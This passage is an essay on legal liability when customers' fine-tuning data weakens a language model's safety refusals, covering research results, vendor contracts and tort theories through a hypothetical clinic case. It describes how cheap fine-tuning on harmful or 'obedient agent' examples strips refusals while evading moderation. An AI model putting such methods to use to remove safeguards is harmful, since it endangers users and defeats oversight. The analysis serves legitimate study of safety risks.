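# Developer liability for safety degradation caused by customers' fine-tuning data

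## How customers fine-tune models and how safety is lost

Developers of large language models often let business customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the customers' own data. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests even when nothing in the data looks dangerous. If someone is then harmed, a court may have to decide whether the developer, the customer, or both must pay, and this is hardest to decide when the developer never saw the data.

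The developer is the company that made the model and offers it for fine-tuning. The customer is the company that supplies the data and uses the resulting model. The model is called the base model before the customer fine-tunes it and the tuned model afterwards.

### From safety training to fine-tuning

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers therefore add safety training. *GradShield* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which the developer first trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of the model's answers to adjust it further. The resulting model will usually decline to explain how to build a bomb.

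Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset. Each example holds a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

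Training adjusts the weights to make the *m* desired answers as probable as possible. No term in the sum measures refusals. The model can therefore improve at the customer's task while its refusals weaken, without the training results showing the customer that they have weakened.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many services train a low-rank adapter instead. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed, training produces two thin matrices B and A, and the tuned model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000. Microsoft uses LoRA in its hosted service because it makes training faster and cheaper. Training an adapter can still reduce safety. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) measured a clear loss with adapters of rank 16.

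Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmless examples weaken safety. New training may overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that training on a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer weakens the model's tendency to decline some requests. Research on models' internals has made the idea of overwriting more precise. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute a "refusal direction" by averaging the model's internal state over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Suppressing that component makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *SafeTune* (2026) summarizes one account in which safety depends on a small region of the weights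 that ordinary task training overwrites. But it also cites work that could not neatly separate the changes that serve safety from those that serve capability, so the mechanism is not settled.

### Measuring the loss

Safety loss means a measured rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning, compared with the base model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For example, Chhabra and colleagues test with 100 prompts from a public list and use a second model to classify the replies as refusals or successful attacks.

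The measured attack success rate depends heavily on how aggressively testers attack the model. In one set of tests, a version of Meta's Llama-2 fine-tuned on medical data had a rate of 0% on plainly worded prompts. The rate was 18.4% when the testers changed how the model picks its words and left out its usual prompt format, and 31% when they used an automated search for strings of text that defeat refusals.

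The measured loss of safety also depends on the grader. Nikkumbh and colleagues tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%. It detected no change in English, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed the loss. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which model had written which answer, each found a rise in Korean too, but put it at roughly 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure. The classifier also flagged more answers to innocent questions after tuning, so its flags probably reflected in part a change of style. A court that relied on the classifier alone would therefore overstate the loss.

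### Who can see the data

In hosted fine-tuning, training runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and the customer never holds the weights. The developer can often read the data the customer uploads. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a service that accepts files with as few as ten examples. After training, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The guide still advises customers to run their own tests. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the tuned model's outputs. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the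 base models.

In other cases, the developer cannot see the customer's data or has agreed not to look at it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out several developers' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS copies each developer's model and training software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to HKU SPACE's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a reprint of AWS guidance, Bedrock's own staff cannot see the training data either. When training runs on the developer's own machines, the developer could open the files but may have promised by contract not to, perhaps because they hold medical records or trade secrets. That developer still runs the training and, unless the contract forbids it, can question the tuned model afterwards. This matters for blame, because a developer whose model runs inside Bedrock can do neither.

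When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines, and the developer may never learn of it. A license can require safety checks, but Qi and colleagues note that such terms are hard to monitor and enforce. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that hosted fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as released ones, because customers can remove the safeguards from both just as cheaply. The two still differ widely for liability, since a host can test a tuned model and decline to serve it.

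### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of the problem in October 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and did the fine-tuning themselves for Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 against the policy. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers graded 5, which is stricter than an attack success rate because half-useful answers don't count. The system prompt stayed the same within each comparison, so it cannot explain the change.

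| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

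Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and, as far as the researchers could tell, set off none of OpenAI's safeguards. The team also wrote ten subtler "obedient agent" examples, short conversations in which the model takes on a new identity as an always-obedient assistant and carries out innocent requests, opening with an eager phrase. These examples contained no toxic words, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them.

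Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakens safety, though less than deliberate attacks do. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, and neither was created to weaken safeguards. Yet after one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers graded most harmful to nearly a third of the harmful test requests. The Llama-2 runs on these datasets used the officially recommended settings, so a customer who followed those settings could expect similar losses. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to greater losses. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than the others.

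Henderson and colleagues found that their tuned models agreed to perform some tasks, such as writing malware, that the harmful fine-tuning examples never covered. They conclude that fine-tuning uncovers existing bad behavior more than it adds new bad behavior. On that reading, each side in a dispute over blame could point to the other, because the developer's training supplied the dangerous ability and the customer's data removed the restraint.

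Later work has found such losses in newer models, though not in all of them. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, an analysis of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, reports large changes in safety, both for better and for worse, and different tests often gave conflicting results for the same model. Fine-tuning can also affect more than refusals. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary customer-support conversations made two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, markedly worse at protecting private information.

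### The legal terms

Someone harmed by a fine-tuned model can try two main kinds of claim. One is negligence, which requires showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the injury. The outcome depends largely on what the defendant could foresee. Since the 2023 experiments, a developer can hardly argue that it could not foresee harmless data sometimes weakening refusals, but knowing that this happens to some customers does not mean it could have predicted the effect of a particular dataset.

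Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether because of a flaw in a single item, the design of the whole line, or a missing warning. This definition is hard to apply to fine-tuned models because the defect could be in the base model, whose refusals were too easy to remove, or only in the tuned model, which did not exist before training on the customer's data. The law may also treat whoever changes a product as a new manufacturer if the change is large or risky enough to be a "substantial modification".

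Either claim requires causation. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or the defect, and the connection must be close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Someone else's later act can break that connection. Qi and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might break it for the developer, at least where the original model could not have served the harmful purpose. They also thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time.

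Under joint and several liability, when two companies are both liable, the injured person can claim the whole loss from either one. Suppose the loss is $1 million and a court puts 80% of the fault on the customer and 20% on the developer. The injured person may collect the full $1 million from the developer, which must then recover $800,000 from the customer. If the customer is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss.

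### The clinic case

In a hypothetical case, a group of clinics wants an assistant that answers patients' messages, so it fine-tunes a hosted model on 5,000 past messages and its staff's replies. The developer runs the training on its own machines but has agreed by contract not to read the messages. None of them is harmful. A patient later asks the assistant how much of a medicine to take. The base model would have refused to answer, but the tuned model names a dose. The patient takes it and is injured as a result.

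Real experiments come close to this. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned several small chat models on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. On a standard set of harmful requests, strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details. Medical data has had mixed effects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that three medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than the models they came from, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. Neither the clinics nor the developer could have predicted the result just from knowing that the data was medical.

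A test after training might not have caught it either, because a question about a dose doesn't resemble a request for malware. Of the 13 categories in which OpenAI tests tuned models, only the one for advice that violates its policies seems likely to cover the patient's question. The case leaves open whether the developer or the clinics ran any test.

The clinics chose the messages and gave the assistant to patients, but they had bought a model that refused such questions and had no obvious reason to think that training it on their own correspondence would change that. The developer knew, or should have known, that harmless data can have this effect, and it sold the training anyway. Should the developer be liable for a loss of safety caused by data it had promised not to read?

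## The view that the customer should answer

One view is that the clinics, not the developer, should pay for the patient's injury. On this view, the developer sold a model that refused dangerous questions, and the clinics changed it for their own purposes. Whoever changes a model and offers it to the public should answer for how it behaves.

The argument rests on what each company knew and chose. The clinics picked the 5,000 messages, decided that software would answer their patients, and could expect some to ask about doses. They also profit, because the assistant saves their staff time. The developer received a file it had promised not to open. It may not have known whether the tuned model would write to patients directly, which is far riskier than drafting replies for a nurse to check.

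Lawyers and economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A nurse at one of the clinics could write down the questions patients ask about medicines, put them to the assistant before launch and read the replies in a day or two. Suppose the tuned model names a dose in 1% of the cases where it should refuse. A test of *n* such cases has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of catching at least one of these answers, or 63% for 100 cases and 95% for 300. The calculation assumes the test questions resemble real ones, and the clinics know far better than the developer what their patients ask.

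### Causation

Qi and colleagues gave this view some support when they remarked that fine-tuning may break the causal link. They added that customers should not simply rely on a model's original safety. In their example, a company that tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren "must make the same safety investment as the original model".

Their remark applies only if the original model could not have served the harmful purpose, and the clinic case only partly meets that condition. The base model probably already contained the information about doses, and a determined user might have obtained it by rewording the question. After fine-tuning, an ordinary patient could get it by asking an ordinary question.

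This patient's injury required both the clinics' data and the developer's training run. A later act is less likely to break the chain of causation when the defendant could foresee it. American law gives manufacturers some defenses when others modify their products, but a developer that ran the modification itself could not rely on them.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Some people argue more broadly that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave general models alone. Computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, a letter written while California was debating SB-1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Ng reasons that the law should stop harmful applications because the builder of a general-purpose model cannot control what others do with it.

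One of Ng's examples is a US ban on fake product reviews, which regulators have not used against model developers. He doubts that a developer could train a model to distinguish a genuine buyer who wants help with a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. His other example is the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes made without consent. It would penalize the people who create and distribute the images, whether they used an image model or Microsoft Paint.

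The point about reviews also applies to the clinics. A sentence naming a dose may be useful in a tool for pharmacists and dangerous in one for patients, and the company building the tool knows which kind it is. But the wrongdoers Ng describes act on purpose, whereas the clinics meant no harm and did not know that the model's refusals had weakened.

His premise also fits released weights better than hosted fine-tuning, because a host keeps control of the tuned model and can withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, scheduled customers' tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg would divide responsibility according to this kind of control.

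### What the contracts provide

Developers' standard contracts already come close to the view that the customer should answer. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they suited the customer's purpose. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026.

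OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add rules for particular products. Users who build custom versions of ChatGPT from instructions and uploaded material are solely responsible, as between them and OpenAI, for any output based on that material. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Clinics that bought from OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the company had offered them a source of dosing information.

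Other companies ask much the same of their customers:

- **Anthropic.** Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, customers must judge whether outputs suit their use and where a human should review them. They must also warn users to check factual claims independently. The terms contain no clause on fine-tuning.
- **Microsoft.** An older edition of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required customers, as appropriate to the application, to test thoroughly and provide meaningful human oversight.
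- **Black Forest Labs.** This maker of image models offers them through Microsoft, under terms that Microsoft publishes. It counts a fine-tuned version as a derivative of its model, and the customer must guarantee that the finished application will always comply with the law.
- **Meta.** For released weights, the license takes the place of a service contract. Meta's license for Llama 2 restricted how people could use the model, as Qi and colleagues note, while its guide encouraged companies to fine-tune the model for their own products.

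These contracts also settle who pays if someone else sues. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from such a claim. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications or content. Suppose the clinics had signed that agreement and paid OpenAI $50,000 over the previous year, and the patient then sued OpenAI and won $1 million. As the agreement is worded, the clinics would owe OpenAI the full $1 million, though a court might read the clause more narrowly if OpenAI was at fault.

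If the patient sued the clinics instead, the clinics could normally recover no more than $50,000 from OpenAI. Their contract capped each side's liability at one year's fees, except for indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and willful misconduct.

Anthropic's terms contain a similar cap, which expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to data they supplied, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. That exception could matter a good deal if a future law required developers to test tuned models.

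Developers also indemnify their customers, but these indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as one that an output copies someone's work. Google Cloud, for instance, describes its two indemnities this way. Such indemnities would not help a clinic facing a claim from an injured patient, whether or not the clinic had fine-tuned the model.

Fine-tuning can still narrow the protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement excluded only "modification" by others, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covered hosted fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the data and OpenAI runs the training. OpenAI's current promise to cover claims about outputs does not apply if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, or if the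 customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The condition about files suggests that fine-tuning alone does not end the protection, since OpenAI would otherwise hardly need that condition.

Anthropic excludes claims arising from the customer's modifications or data. In a list dated April 22, 2026, and since replaced, Google Cloud (2026) covered use of its API with "generally available versions" of Gemini and other named models. It is unclear from the entry whether a version tuned for one customer counts as generally available.

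Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, its promise covers customers of the Azure OpenAI service only if they have put in place every safeguard that the service's documentation requires. When Microsoft extended the promise to that service in 2023, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it covered Microsoft's training data but not a customer's, according to a reprint by AIPressRoom.

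### The privacy argument

If developers had to pay for whatever a customer's data did to a model, they would want to read the data first. A hospital's files may contain medical records, a law firm's may contain clients' confidences, and a manufacturer's may contain unreleased designs. Under a duty to inspect, a technology company's employees would see information that patients gave to their doctors. Customers with the most sensitive data might respond by moving to released weights, which they could fine-tune without the developer checking anything.

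Reading the data might also do little to make the patients safer, and they would lose some privacy. A reviewer who opened the clinics' 5,000 messages would find ordinary correspondence, just as OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the ten "obedient agent" examples of 2023.

Companies' promises about access to customers' training data vary, and many companies do not rule out such access. Amazon's Bedrock is among the strictest, since neither Amazon's staff nor the model's developer can see the training data. Google Cloud states that it does not "persistently store, read, or use" customer data outside the customer's cloud space. When its teams develop something jointly with a customer, they use raw data only with consent and when the work requires it.

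A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allowed Google to use tuning data only for tuning. Google could keep the data to retrain a customer's model when the supported models changed, and would delete it when the customer deleted the tuned model.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was more permissive. OpenAI could use customers' content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat that content as confidential, which limits how they use and share it, but employees with a legitimate need may still read it. Clinics would have needed to sign a separate healthcare addendum before uploading protected patient records to OpenAI.

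A developer on terms like these cannot easily claim that its contract forbade it to read the data. The privacy argument is stronger in the clinic case, where the developer made a specific promise, but even there it counts only against a duty to read the data. The developer can test the tuned model with its own questions without opening the file. If the promise decided liability, a developer could also promise not to look mainly to protect itself.

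### The patient did not sign

The most obvious objection is that the contract binds the clinics and not the patient. A clause that makes the clinics solely responsible cannot take away her right to sue the developer, and European law bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement included a term giving third parties no rights, but such a term does not remove any rights the patient has under general law.

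Defenders of the view can reply that the contract does not need to bind the patient. She may sue either company, and the indemnity then moves the cost to the clinics, which accepted the risk and can insure against it. This works if the customer is large or well insured. But a $1 million judgment could bankrupt a small group of clinics, and an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth little. If the law let the patient sue only the clinics, she would bear the risk that they could not pay. If she could also sue the developer, she could still collect, and that risk would fall on the company that chose the customer and, unlike her, can ask for proof of insurance before the training is sold.

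### Whether the customer could have known

The other objection concerns what the clinics understood when they accepted the risk. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training too much and takes no proper precautions of its own. The model's refusals then weaken without anyone noticing. The clinics are in much the same position, since they never saw the safety training and do not know which refusals it produced. They would probably judge the tuned model by how well it answers patients' messages, and it might do that very well even if its refusals had weakened.

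The clinics also could not match the developer's effort. Qi and colleagues contrast the thousands or millions of data points that go into safety training with the hundred or fewer harmful examples that largely undid it. If "the same safety investment" means work on that scale, few customers could afford it.

Supporters of this view reply that customers only need to check whether the safety training has survived, not repeat it. The clinics could ask the base model and the tuned model the same questions and compare the answers, without knowing how the developer trained either one. The research has been public since 2023, and OpenAI's guide advises customers to run their own tests.

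That reply is convincing for a company with its own AI staff but weaker for the clinics. Someone who does not know that fine-tuning on harmless letters can weaken a model's refusals has little reason to test for it, and general advice to test does not explain the danger.

A specific warning at the moment of upload would help much more. The developer could tell customers that harmless data sometimes weakens refusals, and that they should test the fine-tuned model on questions the base model declined to answer. If the clinics had received that warning and launched the assistant without testing it, the case for making them pay would be strong. But even on this view, the developer should not escape responsibility if it gave no warning.

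## The view that the developer should answer

The opposite view is that the developer should pay for the patient's injury, even though it never saw the clinics' messages. The developer built the refusals, sold a service that can weaken them, and ran the training on its own machines. Its promise not to read the messages does not excuse it, because it could know the training was risky without reading them.

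### What the developer could foresee

Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. By that standard, developers have had notice since Qi and colleagues published their experiments in October 2023. In a policy brief three months later, Henderson and colleagues recommended telling customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and warned that customers who relied on those safeguards could be liable themselves.

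A developer can also foresee losses across its customers as a whole, even if it cannot predict which customers' jobs will cause them. Suppose it runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, and one in 200 weakens refusals enough to endanger someone. It should then expect about 50 dangerous models a year, even if it never inspects the customers' data.

Most experiments measure refusals of plainly harmful requests, and fine-tuning on medical data has had mixed effects. The research therefore gives the developer good reason to warn customers and test tuned models, but it does not show that the developer should have expected the assistant in the clinic case to name a dose.

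### A safeguard that ordinary use removes

Manufacturers have to design for the way people will really use a product. The law professors Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) give the example of a lawnmower that throws up stones (*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of their *Yale Law Journal* article). A warning not to use it on rocky ground should not free the manufacturer from paying a bystander hit by a stone, because people will predictably mow rocky lawns anyway. But someone who drives the mower along a sidewalk is using it so oddly that they can judge the danger better than the manufacturer can.

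Developers can foresee that customers will fine-tune models on their correspondence, and they invite customers to do so. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. If a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests when customers use the service as advertised, an injured person can argue that the product has a design defect.

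The developer could reply that nobody knows how to build refusals that always survive fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues said in 2024 that no existing method was foolproof, but they also listed partial remedies, such as repeating the safety training after the customer fine-tunes the model and filtering the model's answers before users see them. An automatic filter that held back any message naming a dose might have prevented this injury, and it would not have needed the clinics' training data.

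### Paying without being at fault

These arguments are meant to show that the developer did something wrong. Whether the developer should pay is a separate question, and even a careful developer might have to. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone who blasts with dynamite and must compensate a neighbor struck by rubble, even if the blaster took reasonable precautions. The law requires this because blasting is dangerous.

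A developer can also be at fault and owe nothing. If it carelessly skipped its tests, but any reasonable test would have missed the question about the dose, the patient would have trouble showing that the carelessness caused her injury. A developer at fault might also pay her and then recover the money from the clinics under an indemnity.

The difference also affects how much a developer pays. American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, against a defendant that acted maliciously or recklessly. A developer that is only strictly liable would normally owe just the loss.

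### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known argument for making a careful company pay comes from Guido Calabresi. He and Hirschoff start from a formula for negligence associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. A court that uses the formula has to estimate all three.

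Calabresi and Hirschoff would give the court the easier task of deciding which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would bear the loss even if no precaution would have been worth its cost. The court does not need to identify the right precaution, because the party that pays has an incentive to look for it.

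They illustrate this with a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning hardly helps, because users cannot tell whether they are the one in danger. The manufacturer, however, can look for a safer product or a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sold an accurate test with the product, users might become the better judges, but only if they had an alternative. Someone who needs the only drug that will save their life has none, unlike someone at risk from a cosmetic, who can buy another brand.

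A general warning that fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals would leave the clinics in much the same position as those users, knowing that the danger exists but not whether their own assistant has it. The developer knows what its safety training covered, can compare every tuned model with the base model, and can change how it runs the training. It can also study the problem once for all its customers. If 10,000 customers share the cost of $1 million of research, each pays $100. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies keep their safety methods private, so the clinics could not easily repair the model.

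The clinics have advantages too, such as knowing what patients ask, and they could go back to the untuned model. If the developer delivered the tuned model with a set of questions the base model had refused and a report of how the answers had changed, the clinics would be well placed to decide whether to launch it. If they then ignored a bad report, Calabresi's test would probably make them liable. Without such a report, the developer is the better candidate for liability.

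Economic research generally supports placing more liability on developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies in which developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, especially when a model acts with little supervision or the developer knows much more than the company operating it. This result applies only partly to private fine-tuning, where the clinics, not the developer, have read the messages.

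### Weil's proposal for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. He wants courts to treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. His main concern is catastrophe, but his reasoning also covers smaller injuries. When an AI system injures a third party, neither the seller nor the buyer bears the cost, so the price does not reflect the risk. The patient is in a similar position, since she uses the assistant but chose neither the model nor the developer.

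Weil thinks negligence is too narrow to correct this. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, he writes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to judge AI companies just as narrowly, by whether they followed established safety practices. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that only strict liability rewards developers for going beyond those practices. Established practices may not preserve a model's refusals after fine-tuning. Under negligence, a developer that followed them all could owe the patient nothing and have little financial reason to look for a better method.

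In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the interviewer asked Weil who would be liable if company A builds a model, company B fine-tunes it, company C deploys it, and someone is hurt. Weil answered that the injured person might be able to sue all three. Each company whose step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only for negligence. Fine-tuning by another company would therefore not automatically free the developer from liability. But a court might well decide that supplying a model for a clinic's messages is not abnormally dangerous, and the patient would then have to prove negligence.

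Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that covers models changed by others. The injured person would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that fine-tuned the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil writes that if both were innocent, "the buck should stop with the model developer".

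A receptionist who carelessly gave a patient the wrong dose could be liable, so the patient might well meet the first condition. The second condition depends on whether the clinics could foresee the injury. A clear warning from the developer might make it foreseeable and so take the case outside the bill. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to warn their customers, though perhaps also to issue vague warnings about everything.

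Even supporters of strict liability set limits for altered models. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt the companies that deploy their models. One patient's injury would presumably not count as catastrophic. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply ordinary product liability and treat developers as manufacturers "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". The clinics' case could depend on whether 5,000 messages substantially altered the model, and on who counts as having altered it, given that the developer ran the training.

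### The incentive not to look

If the law excused developers from harm caused by data they had not seen, they could avoid liability by promising every customer not to inspect the data, and they could advertise that promise as a privacy feature.

Suppose each untested fine-tuning job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 million injury, which is an expected loss of $1,000. Testing the tuned model costs $200 and prevents 80% of these injuries, leaving an expected loss of $200. The developer's expected cost per job then depends on the rule:

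| Rule | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| No liability when the developer has not seen the data | $0 | $200 |
| Negligence | $1,000 | $200 |
| Strict liability | $1,000 | $400 |

Testing reduces the total cost to everyone from $1,000 to $400, but under the first rule the developer saves $200 by skipping it. Under negligence, a court should find it careless to skip a $200 test that prevents $800 of expected harm. A developer that does test owes nothing under negligence for the injuries that still happen, while strict liability makes it pay for those too.

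Both negligence and strict liability would therefore lead this developer to test. The example is a good argument against excusing developers that do not test, but it does not show that strict liability is better than negligence. Strict liability is better when courts cannot tell which precautions were worthwhile, or when victims cannot prove which ones the developer failed to take.

Liability can also discourage testing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that mostly defends negligence, Ramakrishnan points out that a company's test results can help a victim prove that its product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. He thinks strict liability would solve this problem only partly. Proof that the company knew would still expose it to punitive damages, and proof of causation would damage its defense more, because the victim would no longer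 also have to prove carelessness.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer injures someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or fails to hire competent independent investigators. Such a rule would fit private fine-tuning well, since the investigator would not need the training file. Courts already apply a doctrine of willful blindness to some kinds of deliberate ignorance.

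### Prices and private fine-tuning

Developers would pass much of the cost on to customers. In the example above, strict liability and testing add $400 to the average job, which a business that expects to save thousands would probably accept. But an assistant for patients is riskier than one for hotel bookings, and a developer that cannot read the data may struggle to tell which jobs are dangerous. It might charge everyone more, turn medical customers away, or insist on reading their data. It could avoid some of this by asking what the model is for, testing the result, and pricing the job accordingly.

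Weil replies that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks are greater than the expected benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer, so developers who must pay for all the harm may withhold useful products, such as chatbots that help doctors with diagnoses. Weil would subsidize valuable work instead of letting injured people bear the cost. Ramakrishnan's objection seems weaker for private fine-tuning than for general models, because the customer receives much of the benefit and pays for it, though others also benefit, such as patients who get quicker answers.

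In Ramakrishnan's closest example to the clinic case, a university carelessly fine-tunes its own copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He doubts any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect the university would be careless. He adds that general models have so many possible uses that developers would find the risks hard to foresee and insure.

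This objection is convincing against making developers pay for every change that others make, but it applies less well to the clinics, which were not obviously careless and never held the weights. Insurance also looks more feasible for injuries of this size. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, far above a $1 million claim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making liability insurance mandatory for advanced systems.

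### Small developers and released weights

A large developer can spread the cost of a damages award over thousands of customers, but the same award could put a small developer out of business. Strict liability for all developers might therefore leave the market to a few large companies. Lawmakers could limit it to the largest developers, as the Future of Life Institute's bills do, but the patient would then have a weaker claim if her clinic had bought from a small developer.

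Developers that release weights are in a harder position because they often earn nothing from the people who fine-tune their models and cannot test or withdraw the resulting models. Weil still thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute would limit strict liability for released weights to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release.

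Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects a liability exemption for developers that give their models away. He compares it to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and argues that generosity does not remove the duty to take care. His argument supports liability for a careless release, but it does not show that a careful developer should pay for everything strangers do with the weights.

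Strict liability could also push developers toward releasing weights. Ramakrishnan notes that a hosted service can record how its model is used, and that without such a record victims find it harder to prove which model caused their injury. A developer that chose the riskier kind of release for this reason might have to defend the choice in a negligence case. Strict liability removes that check because the court doesn't consider whether the choice was reasonable.

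### Harm that the data could not predict

The developer's ignorance of the training messages is a poor excuse if reasonable questions to the tuned model would have exposed the problem. This is a reply to critics who also say it is unfair to make a developer pay for an injury that nobody could have predicted from the data.

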